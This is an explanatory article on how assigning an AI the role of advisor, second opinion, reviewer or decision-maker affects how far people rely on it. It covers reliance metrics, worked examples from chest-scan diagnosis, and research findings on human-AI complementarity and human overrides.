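# AI as Advisor, Reviewer or Decision-Maker: How the Role Affects Human Reliance

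## The roles an AI can play in a decision, and how reliance is measured

Human reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is whether people follow or override an AI system's output when they make a decision. Lenders, employers and hospitals use systems that recommend an answer to a person, and those systems are sometimes wrong. Whoever adopts such a system must also choose its role. It can advise the person who decides, check that person's finished work, argue against a choice, or make the decision itself with a person's approval. The role matters because the same AI error can go uncaught in one arrangement and do no harm in another.

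### One scan under five roles

A doctor might examine a chest scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery. An AI has analysed the same scan, and its answer may be wrong.

In the advisor role, the AI recommends an answer ("clot" or "no clot") and the doctor makes the final decision. When the AI gives a second opinion, it and the doctor each judge the same case, and someone compares their answers before the decision becomes final. If the answers differ, the doctor rechecks the scan or consults a colleague. As a devil's advocate, the AI argues against a recommendation or a favoured choice, whether or not it is wrong. If the doctor leans towards "no clot", for example, the AI makes the case for a clot. In the reviewer role, the AI checks the doctor's finished report and flags possible errors. In the decision-maker role, the AI's output takes effect unless a person overrides it.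 For example, the doctor sees "no clot" on an approval screen, and the patient goes home unless the doctor objects. Some arrangements have no approval screen.

Suppose the AI misses a real clot. As an advisor, it shows the doctor "no clot", and the doctor may stop looking. As a reviewer, it raises no flag, so a clot the doctor found stays in the report. As the decision-maker, it sends the patient home unless the approving doctor looks hard enough to disagree. The devil's advocate carries a different risk because even a very accurate system will argue against a doctor who has correctly found the clot.

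A role is therefore a bundle of separate choices, and its name settles only some of them.

| Role | Who makes the final decision | Who judges first | What the AI puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Doctor | Either | A recommended answer |
| Second opinion | Doctor, or a colleague if the answers differ | Either, or both separately | Its own answer |
| Devil's advocate | Doctor | Usually the doctor | Arguments against the favoured answer |
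| Reviewer | Doctor | Doctor | Flags on finished work |
| Decision-maker | AI, subject to override if a person is involved | AI | An answer that takes effect |

Two hospitals can both call their AI an advisor, even if one shows the AI's answer before the doctor looks at the case and the other shows it afterwards. Each hospital also chooses who is responsible for the result, and it can hold the approving doctor responsible for a decision that the AI effectively made.

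### Which roles researchers have tried

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a large language model supported a human decision. It sorts the models' jobs into 17 roles, and a paper could count under several. Researchers mostly used the models to produce or justify an answer. The model explained its own prediction in 19 papers, served as a predictor in 15, and played a persona, such as a medical expert, in 13. It gave a second opinion in only four papers and a counterargument in only eight.

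None of the 17 definitions describes a model that checks a person's finished work. The nearest, "judge", covers models that grade the output of language models. The review also left out systems meant to run without any person, so it doesn't measure how common full automation is. Chappidi and colleagues rank the roles by how much control each leaves to people. Personas and judges are near the end where people have the least control, because they give a verdict that a person can simply adopt. A role they call the implicit reasoner is near the other end, because it helps a person think but gives no answer.

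They then tested whether the role changes the model's own output. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read 100 written reports of chest scans for suspected embolism, half of them from patients who had one. The team had removed every report that used the word "embolism" or a variant, which left the harder cases. Depending on the role prompt, accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, and the model caught between 80% and 94% of real clots. Some prompts asked for a second opinion and stated a doctor's answer. In six reports, the model agreed with the doctor whichever answer the prompt gave. That is a small effect in one older model, and no doctor took part. Still, it means the choice of role can change the AI's error rate before anyone has read the output.

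### Counting acceptance and rejection

The AI is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects its answer. That makes four outcomes. Here they are for an invented doctor who reads 100 scans with an AI that is right on 70 of them:

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (70 scans) | 63 | 7 |
| AI wrong (30 scans) | 18 | 12 |

Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of its correct answers that a person rejects. The doctor's overreliance is 60% and underreliance is 10%. Because the question is yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer gives the correct one, so the doctor's final answer is correct on 75 scans.

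*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment used 122 hard items on which the AI had low confidence, so the gap may be wider on ordinary items. People who rejected a wrong suggestion still answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. Unless a question is yes-or-no, someone who rejects a wrong suggestion still has to find the right answer.

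The remaining measures need the person's first answer. Suppose the doctor had written down an answer for each scan before seeing the AI's, and the two differed on 40 scans. The AI was right on 20 of these and wrong on the other 20. The doctor then switched to the AI's answer on 13 of the scans where it was right and 8 of those where it was wrong, and changed no other answers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
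|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |
| Underreliance | Right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers | 7 ÷ 70 = 10% |
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers | 81 ÷ 100 = 81% |
| Switch rate | First answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from it | 21 ÷ 40 = 52.5% |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) | See below |

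The agreement and switch formulas follow *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). Weight of advice is used when the estimates are numbers. If the doctor first puts the chance of a clot at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the doctor settles on 32%, the doctor has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 12 ÷ 40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

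Papers use different denominators to calculate overreliance, so comparing their figures without checking the denominators can mislead. On 10 of the 18 scans where the doctor accepted a wrong answer from the AI, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the wrong AI answers that differed from the doctor's first answer, which would put this doctor's overreliance at 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a formula that divides by every initial disagreement, whether the AI was right or wrong, which would put it at 8 ÷ 40, or 20%.

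A popular pair of measures avoids part of the problem by including only cases where the person or the AI, but not both, started with the right answer. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who started out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, here 13 of 20 cases, or 65%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who started out right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong, here 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten used this approach, ten used the simpler counts of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected, and two used a scheme based on the AI's dominance over the user.

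Of the 22 experiments in their review, 13 reported overreliance but only 8 reported underreliance, so the harm from relying too little on AI often goes unmeasured. Twenty of the experiments used novices.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

The invented doctor's final answer matched the AI's on 81 of the 100 scans, but the two had agreed from the start on 60 of the 100. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's.

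The agreement rate also counts every accepted answer, right or wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a person who accepts seven of its ten answers, for an agreement rate of 70%. If the person accepts the seven right answers and rejects the three wrong ones, final accuracy is 100%. If the person accepts all three wrong answers and four right ones, it is 40%.

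They also derive what happens when the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy and *A* for the share of answers the person accepts. Expected accuracy is then

*pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*).

With both at 70%, this gives 49% + 9% = 58%, below the 70% that the person would reach by accepting every answer. If the AI is better than chance, overriding it at random lowers the expected accuracy. The more accurate the AI, the fewer answers a person can override without doing worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers will do worse than the AI alone, even if they override every wrong answer.

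So no acceptance rate is correct in itself. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests for excessive reliance that researchers use, including whether people accept the AI's answers more often than the AI is right. Schoeffer's worst case passes that test and still ends at 40%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes a sounder approach. It separates two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell one case from another. An organisation can reduce the first by telling staff to follow the AI more often or less often, but reducing the second requires better information or more skill.

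All these measures depend on the AI giving a single answer that a person can accept or reject, which chatbots often don't do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model may argue for both options, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. The model's influence can also build up over many turns of conversation. They suggest tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the final version and how often people check its sources. The older measures still work for a yes-or-no question about a scan.

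### Why trust needs its own measurement

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is how people behave in each case. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Doctors with no time to check may follow a system they distrust, and doctors who trust a system may override it when they feel sure about a case. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak link between the trust people reported and their reliance.

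Other ratings can mislead in the same way. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. Surveying staff after introducing an AI may be useful for other reasons, but it cannot replace counting what they did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

### Anchoring and automation bias

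Anchoring is the pull of an earlier value or answer on a later judgment. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic demonstration, published in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. If a meaningless number can shift an estimate, an AI's "no clot" can plausibly affect how a doctor reads the scan. The doctor's own first answer can also be an anchor. Schoeffer and colleagues raise this as a weakness of experiments that ask for one answer before the advice and another after it, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Such experiments may understate how far people follow an AI when they aren't asked to answer first.

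Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough. People may act on a wrong prompt or miss something the system did not flag. For example, a doctor might treat a clot that the AI marked by mistake, or overlook one that it failed to mark. A study that scores only the AI's marks cannot detect the second kind of error.

The idea came from aviation. Earl Wiener asked in 1981 whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety, and in the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias among pilots in simulated cockpits. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes from this that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also test whether they leave correct output alone,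 since a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error.

Research on advice between people raised nearly the opposite worry, that people give advice too little weight. In the judge-advisor experiments that Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley helped to establish in the 1990s, one person makes a judgment, hears from an advisor and then decides. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates would mean a weight of advice of 0.5, but people usually give less. *Advice Taking When the Stakes Are High* (2025) reports that an early review put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3 and a later meta-analysis at 0.39. Such averages can combine people who ignore advice with people who adopt it completely.

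Cockpit researchers worried that people follow automated systems too readily, whereas judge-advisor researchers found that people give advice too little weight. The two lines of research also differ in the source of the advice, the task and the order of events. The judge usually commits to an estimate before the advice arrives, while a pilot often watches a system that is already at work. Comparing the two cannot show which difference matters most. Studies of AI-assisted decisions, which surged around 2020 according to Ibrahim and colleagues, adopted the judge-advisor design, with AI as the advisor. As a result, there is far more data on reliance for the advisor role than for any other.

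## Measuring what the person and the AI each get right

Before assigning the AI a role, an organisation needs to measure how often its people are right without the AI, how often the AI is right without them, and how often both are wrong on the same cases. The best role depends on all three. For example, if the AI misses the same blood clots as the doctor, it cannot correct those misses in any role.

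To get the numbers, people judge a set of past cases with known answers, without seeing the AI's output. The AI judges the same cases, and someone counts the four possible outcomes. Here are 100 cases, based this time on averages from real experiments:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 13 | 69 |
| Person wrong | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The AI gets more cases right than the person, 77 to 69. But on 13 cases only the person is right, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90. Both are wrong on the remaining 10 cases, so no arrangement that picks one of their two answers can get those right.

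*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applies the same count to 3,957 items that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as spotting unsafe plans or false claims. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%. At least one of the two was right on 78.0%, which is the ceiling for choosing between their answers. The team chose tasks on which people and models both fail often, so routine work may offer less room for improvement.

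It helps to tabulate cases where the true answer is "yes" separately from those where it is "no". In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay people and four AI models to tell genuine evidence photographs from AI-generated ones. People rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs and missed 34.6% of the fakes. The models never rejected a genuine photograph, but on average they missed 56% of the fakes. A court given only a single accuracy figure would not see that difference.

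A hundred cases are too few for a real decision. The 13 cases that only the person got right have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. With 1,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

### Replacing advice with an independent vote

The averages in the table come from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compared the advisor role with a hybrid confirmation tree. In the tree, a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's influence. At least one person therefore agrees with every final decision. Some breast-screening programmes use AI in a similar way, as one of two independent readers.

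Berger and colleagues reanalysed 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and criminal rearrest. For each case, they took every pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared the tree's decisions with the answers people gave after seeing the AI's advice.

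The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. Rearrest prediction strongly influences that figure because it supplied 1,983 of the 3,220 cases and showed one of the largest gains. The unweighted average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points, and the interval for the gain includes zero in four datasets. The tree was better at recognising positive cases, such as cancers, in every dataset, but better at recognising negative cases in only half.

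The tree also uses more human labour in this comparison, because it needs a tiebreaker in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone. Some of the gain may come from asking a second person, and the reanalysis has no condition in which two advised people share a case. Participants in the original experiments didn't know that their answers would be used to settle disagreements. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might examine the case more carefully or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

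An earlier paper from the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to think the extra person isn't the whole explanation. It compares the tree with a majority vote of up to three people on six datasets. The tree was more accurate in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. In those datasets the AI was more accurate than the average person, so giving it one of the votes helped.

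### The same 100 cases under each arrangement

Berger and colleagues write the accuracy of both arrangements as formulas. Let *h* be the person's accuracy and *p* the AI's. When the AI contradicts the person, let *t* be the share of its right answers that the person adopts and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the person adopts. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, accuracy with advice is

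*hp* + *h*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*pt*.

For the tree, if everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, it is

*hp* + *h*(1 − *p*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ph*.

In each formula, the first term covers the cases that both get right, the second those that only the person gets right, and the third those that only the AI gets right. The formulas differ only in how a disagreement ends. With advice, the outcome depends on how well the person judges the AI, while in the tree it depends on how well a second person judges the case.

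The experiments supply the actual rates. People adopted the AI's opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. For the 100 cases, that gives

56 + (21 × 0.34) + (13 × 0.80) ≈ 73.5 correct.

Tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. The tree therefore gets

56 + (21 × 0.71) + (13 × 0.47) ≈ 77 correct.

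| Arrangement | Correct out of 100 | Wrong AI answers accepted (of 23) | Right AI answers rejected (of 77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 69 | – | – |
| AI advises the person | 73.5 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 77 | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| AI alone | 77 | 23 | 0 |

The tree is more accurate than advice but only as accurate as the AI alone, because it corrects about six of the AI's errors and overturns about six of its right answers. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to pay for the people in this case.

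The tree also accepts more of the AI's errors than an advised person does. In the example, overreliance rises from 55% with advice to 73% with the tree, while underreliance falls from 18% to 8%. The full datasets show the same pattern, with a smaller increase in overreliance. When the AI was right, the tree was right 10.4 percentage points more often than advised people, and when the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 points less often. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

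### Why people gain so little from advice

Berger and colleagues separate poor judgment of advice from too much or too little willingness to take it. They borrow from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, and treat the AI being right as the signal.

Discrimination, written *d′*, measures how differently people treat right and wrong advice. A value of zero means that they adopt both equally often. Response bias, written *c*, measures their general readiness to accept advice whatever its quality. A positive value means that they tend to reject it, and a negative value that they tend to accept it. The formulas use the two adoption rates from before:

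*d′* = z(*t*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ [z(*t*) + z(*f*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes zero. People adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. These values mean that people could barely tell right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting both.

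Suppose the person in the example becomes more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. Even with the ideal bias, the score rises only to about 77.5, hardly better than the AI alone. If the person instead learns to spot every AI error but still switches on only about 10 of the 34 disagreements, the score is just under 79. Getting close to 90 takes both better judgment and more switching. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses a similar benchmark, an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as the real one does but picks the best occasions for it.

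The remedy depends on whether bias or poor discrimination is the larger fault. In one dataset, people classified book reviews as positive or negative with 88% accuracy, compared with the AI's 84%. Their bias was already close to neutral, so only a large improvement in discrimination would have brought advice level with the tree. Elsewhere, people would have done better just by accepting more of the AI's advice. The model identified the better arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons, but it used adoption rates estimated from the same data, so this is a weaker test than predicting new cases.

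### How shared errors shrink the gain

If errors in the 100-case example were independent, the tree would score about 80.5, more than the AI alone. It scores 77 because people and AI tend to fail on the same cases. In the table, both are wrong on 10 cases, compared with about 7 if their errors were independent. People are right on 69% of all cases, but tiebreakers were right on only 47% of those where the first person was right and the AI was wrong, evidently because some of what misleads the AI also misleads people.

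Berger and colleagues modelled this overlap in their earlier paper and found that the tree can beat both the AI and a human majority only when the AI is close to the people in accuracy and its decisions are not too similar to theirs. None of their six datasets met those conditions. The tree was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, even in predicting rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person. A meta-analysis of human-AI experiments found that such combinations often do worse than the better partner alone.

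The tree ignores how confident the person and the AI are, so other ways of combining their answers may do better. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* describes a method by Felipe Yáñez and colleagues that weights each judgment by confidence. It can outperform both partners even where the AI is the stronger one. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows that methods relying on confidence can beat both partners only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain limit. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.8. It falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy.

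Replacing the person with a second AI usually increases the overlap in errors. In the photograph experiment, Tan and colleagues measured the correlation between each pair of judges in which images they got right. It was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, but 0.66 to 0.84 between models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% expected if their errors had been independent. Shi and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, with error correlations of about 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining human experts with AI systems diagnosed more accurately than groups of only people or only AI.

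All of this assumes that someone has measured the AI. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who doesn't know how good the AI is at the task, as is common after a model update. If the person knew, any new information in the AI's answer would be useful. They prove that a person who doesn't know can still be sure of gaining if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to be in the same direction as the person's. The more the two tend to err in the same direction, the better the AI must be, or the worse the person, before a gain is certain.

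In their data, the errors of people and of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, were correlated, at 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of survey experiments. (These figures compare the size and direction of numerical errors, so they are not on the same scale as correlations between right and wrong answers.) A cautious rule for combining the human and AI forecasts brought no improvement on the first set and cut the squared error by less than 3% on the second. These results are a good reason to score the AI on local cases before deciding its role.

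### When the tree loses

The tree depends on a tiebreaker who is reasonably good at the task. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. People were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the AI was right 87% of the time. If errors are independent, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69.5%, compared with 87% for accepting every AI answer. The tree does worse because when the AI is right and the first person is wrong, the tiebreaker sides with the person nearly half the time.

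Even so, the tree was 6.65 points more accurate than plain advice on these reviews. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy only from 51% to roughly 62%, because they often ignored it. When the screen also stated that the AI was about 87% accurate, they reached roughly 75%, 6 points above the tree. Across the four datasets that included explanations or similar additions, Berger and colleagues found the tree more accurate in 11 of 16 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all of which used the hotel reviews.

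The accuracy statement helped because the AI's advice was worth following. Lai and Tan found that people trusted the AI more when they saw any accuracy figure, even a low one, so the same statement about a less accurate AI could have lowered their scores.

Even when people are well above chance, the AI may also be too much more accurate than they are for the tree to be worthwhile. Rearranging the tree's formula gives a rough test: if errors are independent, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only when the square of the person's odds of being right is greater than the AI's odds. A person who is right 69% of the time has odds of about 2.2 to 1, or about 5 to 1 when squared, so the tree is more accurate as long as the AI's accuracy is below about 83%. For a person at 51%, the limit is 52%. Shared errors generally lower these limits, as in the 100-case example, where the tree only ties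 with an AI at 77%.

Advice has a similar limit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's answer as fresh evidence even when it repeats what they already know. When the overlap is moderate, these people perform worse with help from a weak AI than without it, and a very strong AI performs better alone than the people it assists. An assisted person outperforms both the unaided person and the AI only when the AI's strength is between those extremes, and this range narrows as the overlap grows.

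A poor tiebreaker can also eliminate the gain. Berger and colleagues sorted people into low, middle and high performers in the datasets where the same people judged cases with and without AI. Middle performers did 9.7 points better in the tree than with AI advice when a high performer broke ties, but 3.3 points worse when a low performer did. The ranking used the same unaided judgments that went into the tree, so luck probably exaggerates both figures. The tiebreaker still decides every disputed case, so a hospital with only a few experienced readers would do well to use them as tiebreakers.

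## Choosing who makes the final decision

Once an organisation has scored its people and its AI on the same cases, it can decide which of them has the final word. There are four main options. A person can decide after seeing the AI's advice, the AI can decide alone, or the AI can decide unless a person overrides it. The organisation can also split the cases, leaving the AI to decide where it is confident and people to decide the rest. (The hybrid confirmation tree is a variant in which a second person settles disagreements.)

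| Who decides | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with AI advice | The person may know things the AI doesn't | The person rejects good advice or accepts bad advice |
| The AI alone | It keeps the full accuracy of a much stronger AI and saves labour | Nobody catches the AI's errors |
| The AI, unless a person overrides it | The person can stop an obvious mistake | The person overturns right answers, or approves without looking |
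| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere | People spend their time where the AI is weakest | Confident errors go through unseen |

### A person decides with advice

Most of the evidence is about systems in which a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

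The review reports its results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The gap was slightly larger for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27, 95% interval −0.44 to −0.10).

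The average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination did much worse than the AI (−0.54), but when people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (+0.46). One experiment in the review found both patterns using the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they didn't test that explanation.

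The same team has since done a similar analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the figures. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. These figures combine decisions with creative work, and the agents may have misread some papers, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the problem seems to persist with newer AI.

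One objection is that the experiments give people too little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people can learn how accurate they and the AI are if they find out the right answer after each case, and that the losses in the 2024 review may partly reflect the lack of such feedback. If so, the averages describe new users better than people who have used a system for a year.

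Professional experience with the task, at least, is no guarantee. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did. ("Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five senior specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.)

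The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, which helped when those predictions were very confident and hurt when they were uncertain. Assistance also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of what the radiologists had already seen.

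The second mistake, treating the two estimates as independent, can make a diagnosis worse, while underweighting the AI could only have limited its benefit. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%, and the AI also estimates 70%. If the two estimates rested on independent evidence, the combined chance would be about 84%. If both are based on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds almost no information, and the combined chance should stay close to 70%.

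Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. They assigned most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They would have assigned many more to radiologists with AI help if radiologists had combined the information correctly, so training might change the best assignment. The AI dated from 2019, and a stronger one would presumably be assigned more of the cases.

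Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found a related pattern in 377 people who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. People gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21") and could then revise their estimates. They revised most when the recommendation contradicted a strong belief, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong belief. An ideal reasoner who trusted the AI to some fixed degree would revise most when undecided. Advice may therefore have too little effect on people who are unsure, even though they could benefit most from it.

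### The AI decides alone

The case for leaving the decision to the AI is strongest where the AI is far more accurate than people. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

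With gaps that wide, a physician making the final decision risks a great deal by rejecting the AI's advice. But a simulated case leaves out much of what an AI would have to handle if it made the decision. Someone has already examined the patient and written down the findings, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. A case chosen for its difficulty also has a diagnosis to find. In a clinic, many people have a minor illness or none, and the AI's false alarms would lead to tests and treatment they don't need. A generalist who was stuck there could also call a specialist or wait to see how the illness developed. These results are good evidence that the AI reasons better from a given record, but much weaker evidence that it could run a consultation.

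The systems that already decide alone do far narrower tasks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months, without a clinician reading the images first. In the supporting trial at ten primary care sites, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues found that it detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly ruled this out in 90.7% of those without it. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. The FDA has also cleared competing systems such as EyeArt and AEYE-DS, and Medicare pays for this kind of test.

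Even here, the AI makes the final decision only when its result is negative. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. About one in eight people with the disease would get a negative result, and nobody would check it until the next screening. That is easier to accept for a disease that usually progresses slowly, and in patients who might otherwise have had no eye examination. The same error rate would be much harder to defend for blood clots in the lung, which can kill within hours if missed.

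Autonomous systems of this kind are exceptions. As Agarwal and colleagues note, approved AI tools for clinical decisions typically support a clinician.

### The AI decides, and a person may override it

An override looks like free insurance, because the person can correct the AI's errors and leave everything else alone. Whether it raises accuracy depends on how selective the person is. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy on a yes-or-no question, *r* the share of its wrong answers that the person overturns, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person overturns. Final accuracy is then

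*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

This is higher than *p* only if *r*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The hypothetical doctor who read 100 scans with an AI overturned 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, that raised accuracy to 75%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the doctor behaved the same way, the doctor would correct 4 errors and create 9, and accuracy would fall to 85%. This doctor would break even with an AI that is right 80% of the time. The test is stricter on open questions such as a diagnosis, where the person who rejects a wrong answer must also find the right one.

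The better the AI gets, the more harm a well-meaning person can do by overriding it. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an overview in the psychology magazine In-Mind, lists baggage screening, face matching and spotting fake reviews among the tasks where people who could override a more accurate system lowered its accuracy. It gives three reasons: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate how accurate the AI is, and they trust human judgment more than a machine's.

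In-Mind nevertheless rejects removing people, partly on ethical grounds and partly because it would fix performance at the AI's level. The second reason applies only where people can realistically outperform the AI. A better argument for an override is that some errors do more harm than others. If a missed clot does twenty times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, a doctor who catches one miss and orders nine needless scans has done more good than harm, even though accuracy has fallen. An organisation could therefore limit the override to preventing the more harmful error, so that the doctor can add a suspected clot but cannot dismiss one the AI has flagged. The override would offer no protection if the doctor approved everything because the decision no longer felt like theirs.

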